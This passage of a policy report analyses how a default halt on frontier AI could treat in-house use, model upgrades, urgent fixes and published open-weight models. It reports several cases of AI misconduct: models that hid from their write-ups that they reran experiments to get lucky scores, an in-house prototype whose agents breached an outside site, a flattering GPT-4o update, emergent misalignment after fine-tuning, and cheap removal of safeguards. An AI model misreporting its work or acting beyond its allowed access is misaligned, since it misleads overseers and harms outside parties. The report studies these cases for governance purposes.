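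Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". On the lawyers' reading, an internal hacking test is plainly testing, so the Act does not apply to it until the company sells the model. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about a system's intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend to test the agents on Hugging Face.

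The other side can point to the word "prior". Claude Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for about nine months when it contacted the Philadelphia police, so that testing came after its release. The same applies to GPT-5.6 Sol if it was already on the EU market when the breach happened. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, a duty that would mean little if all of a company's laboratory work were exempt.

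The Commission therefore has a fairly good argument about released models but a poor one about OpenAI's prototype, which would be Model B in this scheme. The duties for general-purpose models belong to companies that place those models on the market. Under the Act's preamble, they should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses Model B only for research could probably rely on this, although doing so would be harder once the model was writing software for a commercial product. Ordinary law against computer intrusion still applies, but it deals with damage after it has happened.

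A default halt that copied the EU's wording would exempt most of Model B's work. The halt's drafters could limit the exemption to models below the frontier, or to tests that a regulator had approved.

### How much existing models speed up AI research

METR tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company using Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions simply add up, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

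The estimate depends heavily on the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and METR got only 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but its reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders cannot check the most important step in the argument.

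If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress:

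speed-up in methods = (2 − compute's share of earlier progress) ÷ methods' share of earlier progress.

With equal shares this gives 3, and if methods supplied two-thirds of earlier progress it gives 2.5. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of each. To triple it with the same computing power, a company needs nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

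Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits Cotra's figure well. But staff estimates are poor evidence. METR gave little weight to Anthropic's staff survey when it reviewed the company's February risk report, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had made them a median of three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming the code was as good as before, though some colleagues disagree.

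Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress, which it defines roughly as a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. The company told investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks the company already has.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, isolated one part of research, which is choosing experiments and interpreting their results. In eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test described each experiment in words, a separate coding agent carried it out on a single H100 chip, and the model decided what to try next. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing per attempt and no AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each task and calculated

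compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed for the same score.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled at a steady rate throughout, about every 14.6 months.

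*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new post-training method. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method. Adjusted for the extra time it took, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

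Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Two newer models, which were probably trained on the human paper, still did not fully match its result, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

These results can all be right, because the models had different amounts of human help. At Anthropic, people choose the problems, notice when a result looks wrong and discard bad ideas, so a model can double the company's pace without being able to do the whole job. TasteVal supplies the problem and a quick, reliable score. Epoch's two models had to find an idea, make it work and judge honestly whether it had worked. Both were also older than the model that did best on TasteVal.

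Recent tests by METR fit this pattern. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction is worth taking.

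METR's company-wide estimate is the most relevant of these for Model B, since skilled people would be working with it. Failing Epoch's test would not be a reason to leave such a model out of the rule.

### The case for leaving in-house use free

Safety researchers would lose a good deal if a halt cut off their access to the strongest models. Some failures appear only in capable models, so researchers need those models to study them. They also hope models will do much of the safety work, though for now that help is limited. In a test at Anthropic, models chose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. But a model that is poor at choosing projects can still run the experiments once a person has chosen one.

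Companies can add that inspection is intrusive, because inspectors would read unpublished research and staff messages, and a leak could give a competitor the results of years of work. In-house use also looks like the least dangerous kind, because the company knows every user and can switch the model off.

The July breach is a good answer to that last point, because an in-house prototype harmed people outside the company and its developer did not notice for nearly two weeks. The worry about leaks is more serious, and it is also a safety concern, since a leaked method for speeding up AI research would help every developer that ignored the halt. That risk justifies holding inspectors to strict secrecy but not doing without them, particularly when four of the largest developers have already let METR examine their internal models.

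Safety research justifies permission for specific projects, not for everything a company does with Model B. A regulator could approve a project, cap its computing power and require the company to log the model's actions. But safety work and capability work overlap. The subjects in TasteVal include making models resist hostile prompts and training language models from scratch, and the same model was good at designing experiments across the set. A company with permission to use Model B on the first subject could easily move it to the second, so inspectors would have to examine the experiments and not only the project's title.

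## When an upgraded model counts as a new one

A company allowed to keep using its existing models will want to keep improving them, as Model A's developer does when it turns A into Model C. If the law treats C as the same model as A, A's safety case or exemption also covers C. But if the law treats every changed version as a new model, the developer needs a regulator's permission even to correct a spelling mistake in a prompt. Drafters need a rule somewhere between these two, and most of the rules in existing laws and company policies would miss important upgrades.

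### How a finished model becomes more capable

Reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest gains. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company made it from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check. An experimental version trained with reinforcement learning alone raised its score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, from 15.6% to over 70%. DeepSeek later reported in Nature that this run took about 101,000 hours of chip time, less than 4% of the 2.8 million that V3 had needed. Other developers have used far more computing power for reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

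Fine-tuning can take even less compute. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the same contest rose from 27% to 50%. The fine-tuning took at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the roughly 3.5 × 10^24 used in the original training run. The contest has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to seven more correct answers, but the model also improved from 49% to 57% on a larger set of advanced science questions.

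The worked solutions came from a Google model, so this was also distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. The model scored 47% on the contest after reinforcement learning and 73% after training on R1's outputs. A developer that improves one in-house model can therefore pass much of the improvement on to its other models at low cost.

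Developers can also improve the software around a model without changing its weights. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that changing only this software moved GPT-5's score on a standard programming test by up to 11%, and that of the open model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Tools such as a web browser can raise scores further. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 25% without tools and 39% with them, though some of that gain may have come from looking answers up.

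Finally, the model can do more computation for each answer. xAI raised the same score to 44% by running several copies of Grok 4 on each question in parallel. Muennighoff and colleagues used a simpler method: whenever their model produced the signal to stop reasoning, they replaced it with the word "Wait", which made the model continue. This added about seven percentage points on the mathematics contest. That is only two questions, so it is weak evidence by itself.

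Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such gains in 2023:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one ÷ training compute actually used.

Most of the techniques surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have, usually for under 1% of the original training cost. The models studied are long obsolete, but it is still useful to express improvements as equivalent increases in training compute. Leading companies rarely publish the figures needed to calculate this for their newest models, so the best-documented examples are open models from 2025.

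### A share of the original computation

The best-known numerical test for modified models comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Somebody who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one if

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used to train the original.

The legal test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission offers the fraction only as an indication. It chose a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that modifiers will become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

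The test does not apply to the original developer. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and everything its developer later does to it belongs to the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says that later development by the original provider is "never a new model". The definition works reasonably well under the AI Act, because the developer of a high-risk general-purpose model must keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model exists, including after an upgrade.

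The same definition would be a serious mistake in a default halt, where the developer needs permission for a particular model. Permission for Model A would extend to Model C and to every later model the developer made from it without starting again from scratch. The EU's transition period already has a mild form of this problem. The European Commission applies the extra time for models first marketed before August 2025 to their entire lifecycle, so a developer that heavily retrained such a model in 2026 would still get the extra time.

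Suppose a halt applied the one-third test to original developers as well. Model A took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so the threshold is 10^26. Over two years, its developer gives it four upgrades of 5 × 10^25 operations each. Each upgrade is one-sixth of the original run, so none requires a new safety case. The developer has followed the rule while adding 2 × 10^26 operations in total, twice the threshold.

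Adding together the computation used for each upgrade fixes this. The total reaches exactly one-third with the second upgrade and passes it with the third. The Commission's wording refers to the computation used for "the modification" and leaves open whether a series of modifications counts as one, so the rules for a halt should state whether it does.

It should also fix the starting point for the comparison. If the developer compares each upgrade with the latest version, each one looks smaller than the last, at 17%, 14%, 12.5% and 11% of the version before it. Even a regulator that adds the upgrades up has to decide which version to measure from after it accepts a new case. If it accepts one after the third upgrade and measures from there, the baseline rises to 4.5 × 10^26, and the developer may add 1.5 × 10^26 before the next case instead of 10^26.

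The larger problem is that a fractional limit allows the most additional compute for the largest models. Model A's developer could use 10^26 operations on a single upgrade, which is ten times the total at which EU law presumes a model poses systemic risk. The reinforcement learning that transformed DeepSeek's model used less than 4% of the original chip time, so the upgraded model would not have counted as new under a limit of one-third.

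The Commission has a stricter rule for modifiers who do not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it. If the original poses systemic risk, their threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. All four upgrades in the example exceed that. A modifier who knew how much computation Model A took could therefore use thirty times as much as one who did not before reaching the threshold, even if both were making the same change.

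### Counting total computation

Another approach is to add up all the training a model has had. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This works well for a model that reaches the frontier through upgrades. A model that started at 8 × 10^25 operations and received three upgrades of 10^25 each would cross the threshold with the third, even though no single run exceeded it.

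But the count determines only whether the law covers a model. Model A in the example was over the threshold from the beginning, so none of its four upgrades affects its coverage. For later changes, the statute requires a developer to publish a new report before or when it deploys "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Each large developer's published safety framework has to describe how the company decides that a modification is substantial, so the company in effect writes its own test. That may be acceptable when a substantial modification only triggers another report, but under a default halt it could mean months of lost sales, which would give the developer a strong reason to define the term so that few modifications qualify.

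California's earlier and stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced a new covered model. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models and the derivatives under their control. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an American think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the shutdown requirement.

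The table applies these tests to the four upgrades, assuming that a halt extends each test to the original developer. It also includes the 10% allowance from Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch and the post-training limit from the draft treaty on superintelligence.

| Test | Line for Model A | Result for four upgrades of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| One-third of the original, each upgrade separately | 10^26 | No upgrade passes it |
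| One-third of the original, upgrades added together | 10^26 | The third upgrade passes it |
| European Commission's rule when the original computation is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | Every upgrade passes it |
| State of California's total | 10^26 | Model A was over it before the first upgrade |
| Fixed amount in S.B. 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | Every upgrade passes it |
| 10% allowance in the sketched safety case | 3 × 10^25 | Every upgrade passes it |
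| Draft treaty's limit on post-training | 10^23 | Every upgrade is illegal |

A fixed amount counted from the last accepted safety case seems the best of these. The developer can calculate it in advance and gains nothing by splitting an upgrade into parts, and the amount does not grow with the model. An inspector would also have to measure only the new training, because estimates of a model's whole history are much rougher. The Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, which for Model A is 9 × 10^25 operations, nearly the size of two upgrades.

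Even a perfect count of training computation would miss some gains from distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to generate private training data, including data it discarded, but not the computation used to train the model that generated the data. A developer could therefore upgrade an in-house model, use it to generate training examples, and improve Model A on them with a run well below the threshold. To prevent this, a halt could require a new safety case whenever a covered model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, whatever the size of the run.

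### Measuring gains, or waiting six months

Since the regulator cares about computation mainly as a guide to ability, it could measure ability directly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did this. It committed Anthropic to a full assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities whenever the model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. That meant either a gain on automated tests in risky subjects equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computation, much as Davidson and colleagues' unit does.

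In the worked example, Model A's actual training total rises from 3 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, an increase of only two-thirds. But suppose each upgrade is worth as much as multiplying training compute by 1.5. The gains compound to

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1,

so the fourth upgrade takes the model past the fourfold line. Small upgrades add up properly here because the comparison is always with the last fully assessed model. The test also covers distillation and better software, provided the developer runs it with the same tools that customers or staff will use.

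Effective compute is hard to measure from test scores because the conversion requires a reliable trend, and that trend breaks down when a model answers nearly every question correctly. A model could also gain a dangerous skill that the tests do not cover. Anthropic explained in its policy that it used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

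A timer leaves no room for argument about whether it has run out, but its length is hard to choose. The policy's first version required testing every three months. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round three days late because its staff were improving the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. But models can improve a lot in six months. The experimental efficiency that Jaffe and Sherburn measured in leading models doubled about every three months, which would allow two doublings between assessments. Much of that progress came from new models, and upgrades to an old one might bring slower gains.

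Neither trigger appears in the main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company's policy page still listed as current on 2 December. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and the riskier ones it uses internally. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

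Anthropic gives a reasonable explanation for the change, writing that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It therefore asks for a strong argument, similar to a safety case, instead of a fixed score. But without one, outsiders cannot easily tell when the company should have published an analysis and did not. The policy also compares a new release with the most capable model whose risks the company has already analysed in public, so an upgrade to a weaker, cheaper model might need no separate analysis, even if many more people use it.

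METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies, nine of which addressed when or how often they would evaluate their models. A default halt could not rely on those schedules, because each company can change its own. Anthropic itself recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether the analyses are adequate.

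### A software change that no compute test detects

Suppose the regulator accepted a safety case for Model A partly because the model succeeded in only 2% of its attempts at a difficult hacking exercise. The developer then writes a short program that starts 50 attempts at once and stops when one of them works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

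The finding that supported the safety case is no longer true of the product, even though every compute test in the table gives the same result as before. There has been no new training, so the weights are the same and the total is still 3 × 10^26 operations.

The true gain would be smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not fully independent. The method also requires a way to recognise success. This is often easy in hacking, where the program either gets into the system or does not, but nobody can check fifty research proposals so quickly.

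In June 2025, Anthropic described a research tool in which one copy of Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The tool scored 90% higher than a single copy of Opus 4 on Anthropic's own test of research questions. Such systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so much of the gain probably came from extra computation while the tool was running, which training compute doesn't include.

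A halt could limit the computation a model may use on each task, as well as the total used to run an exempt model. Inspectors could use the developer's records to check compliance with the per-task limit, although a customer could get around it by splitting a task across several accounts. The limit would slow gains in capability, but a better-designed program would still get more from the same amount of computation.

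### Changes that break an assumption

A more general test is whether a change makes any part of the accepted safety case untrue. The case for Model A might assume that the model has no access to the open internet, runs as at most ten copies on one task, fails certain hacking exercises and works behind a filter that blocks known attacks. Giving the model a browser would make the assumption about internet access untrue. A program that runs fifty copies would exceed the limit on copies, and the model would probably no longer fail the hacking exercises. A large training run that only taught the model Welsh might leave every assumption true, though the developer would have to test the model to be sure.

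American nuclear regulation has used a similar rule for decades. The operator of a nuclear power plant may change the plant without prior approval unless the change meets any of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident analysed in the plant's safety report and the possibility of a new type of accident. The operator makes this judgement itself, keeps a written record and reports its changes to the regulator at least every two years. EU law has a narrower version for AI. If the European Commission accepts a developer's argument that a large model poses no systemic risk, the developer must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

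The nuclear rule works because engineers can usually calculate what a new pump will do, but AI developers often cannot predict the effect of even a little training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The training was tiny and made the model no more capable, so neither a compute test nor a capability test would have required a new safety case. A rule requiring one whenever an assumption about the model's behaviour no longer held would have applied, but only if somebody had retested that behaviour.

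This test therefore also depends on measurement. After each change to the weights, the developer would have to rerun a standard set of capability and behaviour tests, which it could largely automate. More expensive work, such as weeks of testing by outside experts, would be needed only if those results or the size of the change raised concerns.

It also depends on how well the developer wrote the case. An assumption that the model will have "appropriate" tools permits almost any tool, so the regulator should reject a case with such wording. Some assumptions will be missing because nobody thought of them. A fixed compute limit and a deadline are crude, but they are a useful backup against these omissions.

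An assumption in a safety case can fail without any action by the developer. A user may publish a prompt that defeats the filter, or another company may release a tool that makes Model A much better at hacking. The developer should have to review the safety case once it learns that an assumption is false, whoever caused the change.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

Developers would be reluctant to look for broken assumptions if each one meant writing a new safety case. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose that developers revise the case continuously. They borrow from a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, in which engineers attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety argument. For Model A, one indicator might be the share of known attacks that the filter stops, with a minimum of 99%. When the figure falls below the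 minimum, software marks the claim as unsupported and shows which other claims depend on it. People then repair that part of the argument or restrict the model. The researchers demonstrate the system on a safety case about hacking ability, but no regulator has yet used such a system to supervise a frontier model.

An updated case would also reduce the regulator's workload. Four complete cases for Model A's four upgrades would repeat most of their contents, such as the description of the company's security. With an updated case, the regulator could examine the changes and the claims they affected.

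The regulator could also approve some changes before the developer makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration already does this for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Model A's developer might get permission for monthly fine-tuning of up to 10^24 operations, as long as the model's scores on dangerous skills stayed below stated limits. A version that exceeded a limit would stay out of service until the regulator reviewed it.

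A safety case, like a model, can change a great deal through revisions that each look harmless. The original North Sea regulations dealt with this by requiring operators to get HSE's acceptance before a material change and to submit a fresh case every three years. In 2005, HSE replaced the three-yearly submission with a thorough review at least every five years. Either interval would be far too long for a frontier model upgraded several times a year. A complete review every six months or after a fixed amount of further training, whichever came first, would be more suitable.

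### Fixes that cannot wait

A rule that covered every change to a model would also cover repairs. Attackers keep looking for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and developers have to respond quickly. In 2024, Anthropic described planned safeguards that included rapidly retraining the classifiers that screen conversations and, when no patch was ready, changing the model's instructions. If the regulator took 30 days to review each change and the developer found one weakness a week, four fixes would usually be waiting for approval while people could still exploit the weaknesses.

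An OpenAI update in 2025 shows why developers need to act fast and why they need supervision. On 25 April, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three days later, the company began returning users to an earlier version. By then it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. A regulator that reviewed the update beforehand might have prevented the problem, but one that had to approve the return to the old version could have prolonged it.

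Going back to the last accepted version should therefore never need permission. Nor should changes that only restrict a model, such as tightening a filter, removing a tool or closing an account. Repairs to the company's ordinary software need even less supervision. If OpenAI had found the flaw in its package-storage program before the agents used it in July, the company should have been free to fix it within the hour.

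Fixes that change the weights are harder. Betley and colleagues found that a little fine-tuning can have unintended effects. A reasonable compromise would let the developer release such a fix at once if it passed the automated tests and stayed under a small compute limit. The developer would have to notify the regulator within a day, and return to the previous version after 30 days if the regulator had not accepted the change. This would also reduce the conflict with the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, which might forbid a developer from training an existing model to refuse dangerous requests.

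Developers would be tempted to describe ordinary upgrades as fixes. American medical device rules also offer a useful limit here. A software change usually needs no new clearance if the manufacturer makes it solely to strengthen cybersecurity and it has no other effect on the device. An equivalent exemption for Model A would not cover a fix that came with a new feature or a higher score on dangerous skills. A developer who needed to close a security hole quickly would then have a good reason to leave everything else out of the update.

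## Open-weight models that have already been published

OpenAI could undo the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days because it controlled every copy of the model. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published in August 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and reports more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face alone.

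### What publication removes

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once someone has downloaded a copy of a model, its developer can no longer monitor that copy, limit its use or withdraw it. If Model D's developer publishes a safer version, people can keep using the old one, and those who want to misuse the model presumably will.

A default halt would still require Model D's developer to stop training a successor, close its own hosted service for the model and perhaps take the weights off its official pages. Customers of the hosted service would lose access immediately, but a business that ran Model D on its own servers could keep using it and pass the weights on to others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped to deal with models that nobody can recall.

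### How durable built-in safeguards are

Some safeguards are part of the weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies the safeguards too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also try to remove dangerous knowledge from them. If these safeguards lasted, they would partly make up for the lack of monitoring.

Safeguards on open-weight models have not lasted well so far. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with advisers from 30 countries, that methods for reducing the risks of these models "remain immature". A small amount of further training can undo both kinds of safeguard. Inventors of more resistant methods often report that their methods withstand hostile training on thousands of examples. When other researchers test them, according to Casper and colleagues, even the best withstand only several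 hundred training steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a step can use more than one example, but even a method that survived thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes.

Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

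A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This seems to work best for whole fields of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and less well for simple behaviors such as refusing a request. Results vary, and one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, although it threw out many harmless documents. A model trained on filtered data can still answer questions about the missing subject if the user supplies a textbook.

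Model D has already been trained, so its developer can no longer filter the training data. If the developer did filter it beforehand, a regulator should give some credit for that. Otherwise the regulator should assume that anyone can remove Model D's safeguards, and judge the model by everything it can do. Few developers have published the tests this would require. In their survey, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported before release how it behaved after hostile fine-tuning.

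### Taking models off download sites

Uko (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an American ban on Chinese models "nearly impossible to enforce". In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) opposes a general ban on open models but would outlaw those that fail a safety review. He is more optimistic about enforcement, arguing that people have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on a large company's cloud servers, and American law applies to both.

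A regulator could order Hugging Face to remove Model D. This would stop most casual users. The order would be easy to enforce against exact copies because software can recognise a file by its digital fingerprint. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so finding versions of Model E is harder. Researchers have developed methods to infer from the weights whether one model descends from another, and developers can also embed a hidden watermark. But sites already struggle to find models that break site rules, and Hugging Face has more than 3 million models to check.

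Removal does not affect copies that people already have, foreign download sites, direct sharing between users, or the dark-web forums where, as Bengio and colleagues note, some models already circulate. MacCarthy accepts that a ban would drive models underground, and thinks this would make them unattractive to ordinary companies. He is probably right about those companies, but the people a regulator most worries about are also the most willing to use these other sources.

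An order to remove Model D would mainly burden people who use it or its descendants harmlessly. Removing everything descended from a popular family like Qwen would eliminate more than 170,000 models, many of them too small to matter. A sensible order would cover only full-size versions and let approved researchers keep access.

### Cloud hosts

It is easy to store a large model but expensive to run one. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running it at a useful speed means keeping the weights in the memory of AI chips:

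number of chips ≥ size of the weights ÷ memory per chip.

If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, holding 1,400 gigabytes takes about 7.3 chips (1,400 ÷ 192), so the user needs at least eight. Few people own a server like that, so most would rent one or pay a company that already runs the model.

A company that offers Model D as a service can monitor its customers, close their accounts and switch the service off, just as the developer of a hosted model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models and recommends that policymakers pay more attention to the firms that provide access. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against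 broad restrictions on open models, according to an article in Lawfare. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports procurement bans and technical defences by mid-October, but no blanket ban.

A cloud company that only rents out computers knows who its customer is and how many chips the customer uses, but usually not which model is running. A regulator could make large customers declare which models they run and have inspectors check some of the declarations. Having cloud companies look inside every customer's machine would destroy the confidentiality that leads many businesses to run their own copy of a model.

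Rules for hosts don't cover foreign hosts, small models, or anyone with enough hardware to run a model themselves. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, describes programs such as Ollama and LM Studio that run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see them. Gomes objects more broadly that restrictions push people to places where nobody can supervise them. That could happen if a halt closed every legal way to use Model D. It is less likely if some hosts can get permission to offer the model under supervision, because most customers would find that easier than running a server in secret.

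### Large-scale fine-tuning on rented computers

Cloud companies could also report customers who rent enough chips to turn Model D into a much stronger Model E. Suppose the reporting line is 10^23 operations, the draft superintelligence treaty's limit on post-training, and that an AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then

chip-hours = 10^23 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69,000.

A customer could do this in three days on 1,000 chips. It would cost about $210,000, assuming a price of $3 per chip-hour. It would take a year on a single eight-chip server. Cloud companies would easily notice an order for 1,000 chips, but they would all have to report to one regulator to stop a customer from splitting the work among several of them.

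By the same arithmetic, this rule would miss fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training. Researchers did this for a few hundred dollars or less in the experiments that Toh and Jain review. At the assumed price, $200 buys about 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the reporting line. Those experiments used older and smaller models than Kimi K3, but even at a hundred times the cost, the work would stay below the line. Lowering the line would not help much, because it would then cover a huge number of ordinary customers who fine-tune models for customer service or translation.

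The rule would therefore limit how much more capable Model E can become, but not how readily it complies with dangerous requests. The burden would be modest because few customers would have to report anything. The rule would miss companies with their own data centres, though a regulator could find many of these companies from chip sales.

### Businesses that use the model

A law could also forbid businesses to use Model D in their products or for their own work. Large companies would mostly obey, since they have auditors, insurers and a lot to lose. Governments can start with themselves, as the United States did in October when it barred federal agencies from using DeepSeek (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*).

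Some employees would ignore the ban. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that staff were using public AI tools their organisation had prohibited. A business ban also wouldn't stop private individuals, criminals or foreign competitors from using the models.

This is the most expensive of the restrictions on use. Many American start-ups and larger businesses have built products on Chinese open models, partly because these are cheap and easy to adapt. These businesses would need time to replace Model D, as customers of Model A would. Most of them depend on a host, so a regulator could achieve much of the same effect by supervising the hosts. A separate rule for businesses would be most useful for covering companies that run Model D on their own servers at a scale similar to a host's.

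### What export controls can still do

American export controls do not normally apply to technology that the public can obtain freely. In January 2025, the US government introduced a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the control did not cover published weights, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. The government never enforced the rule and formally cancelled it in November 2026.

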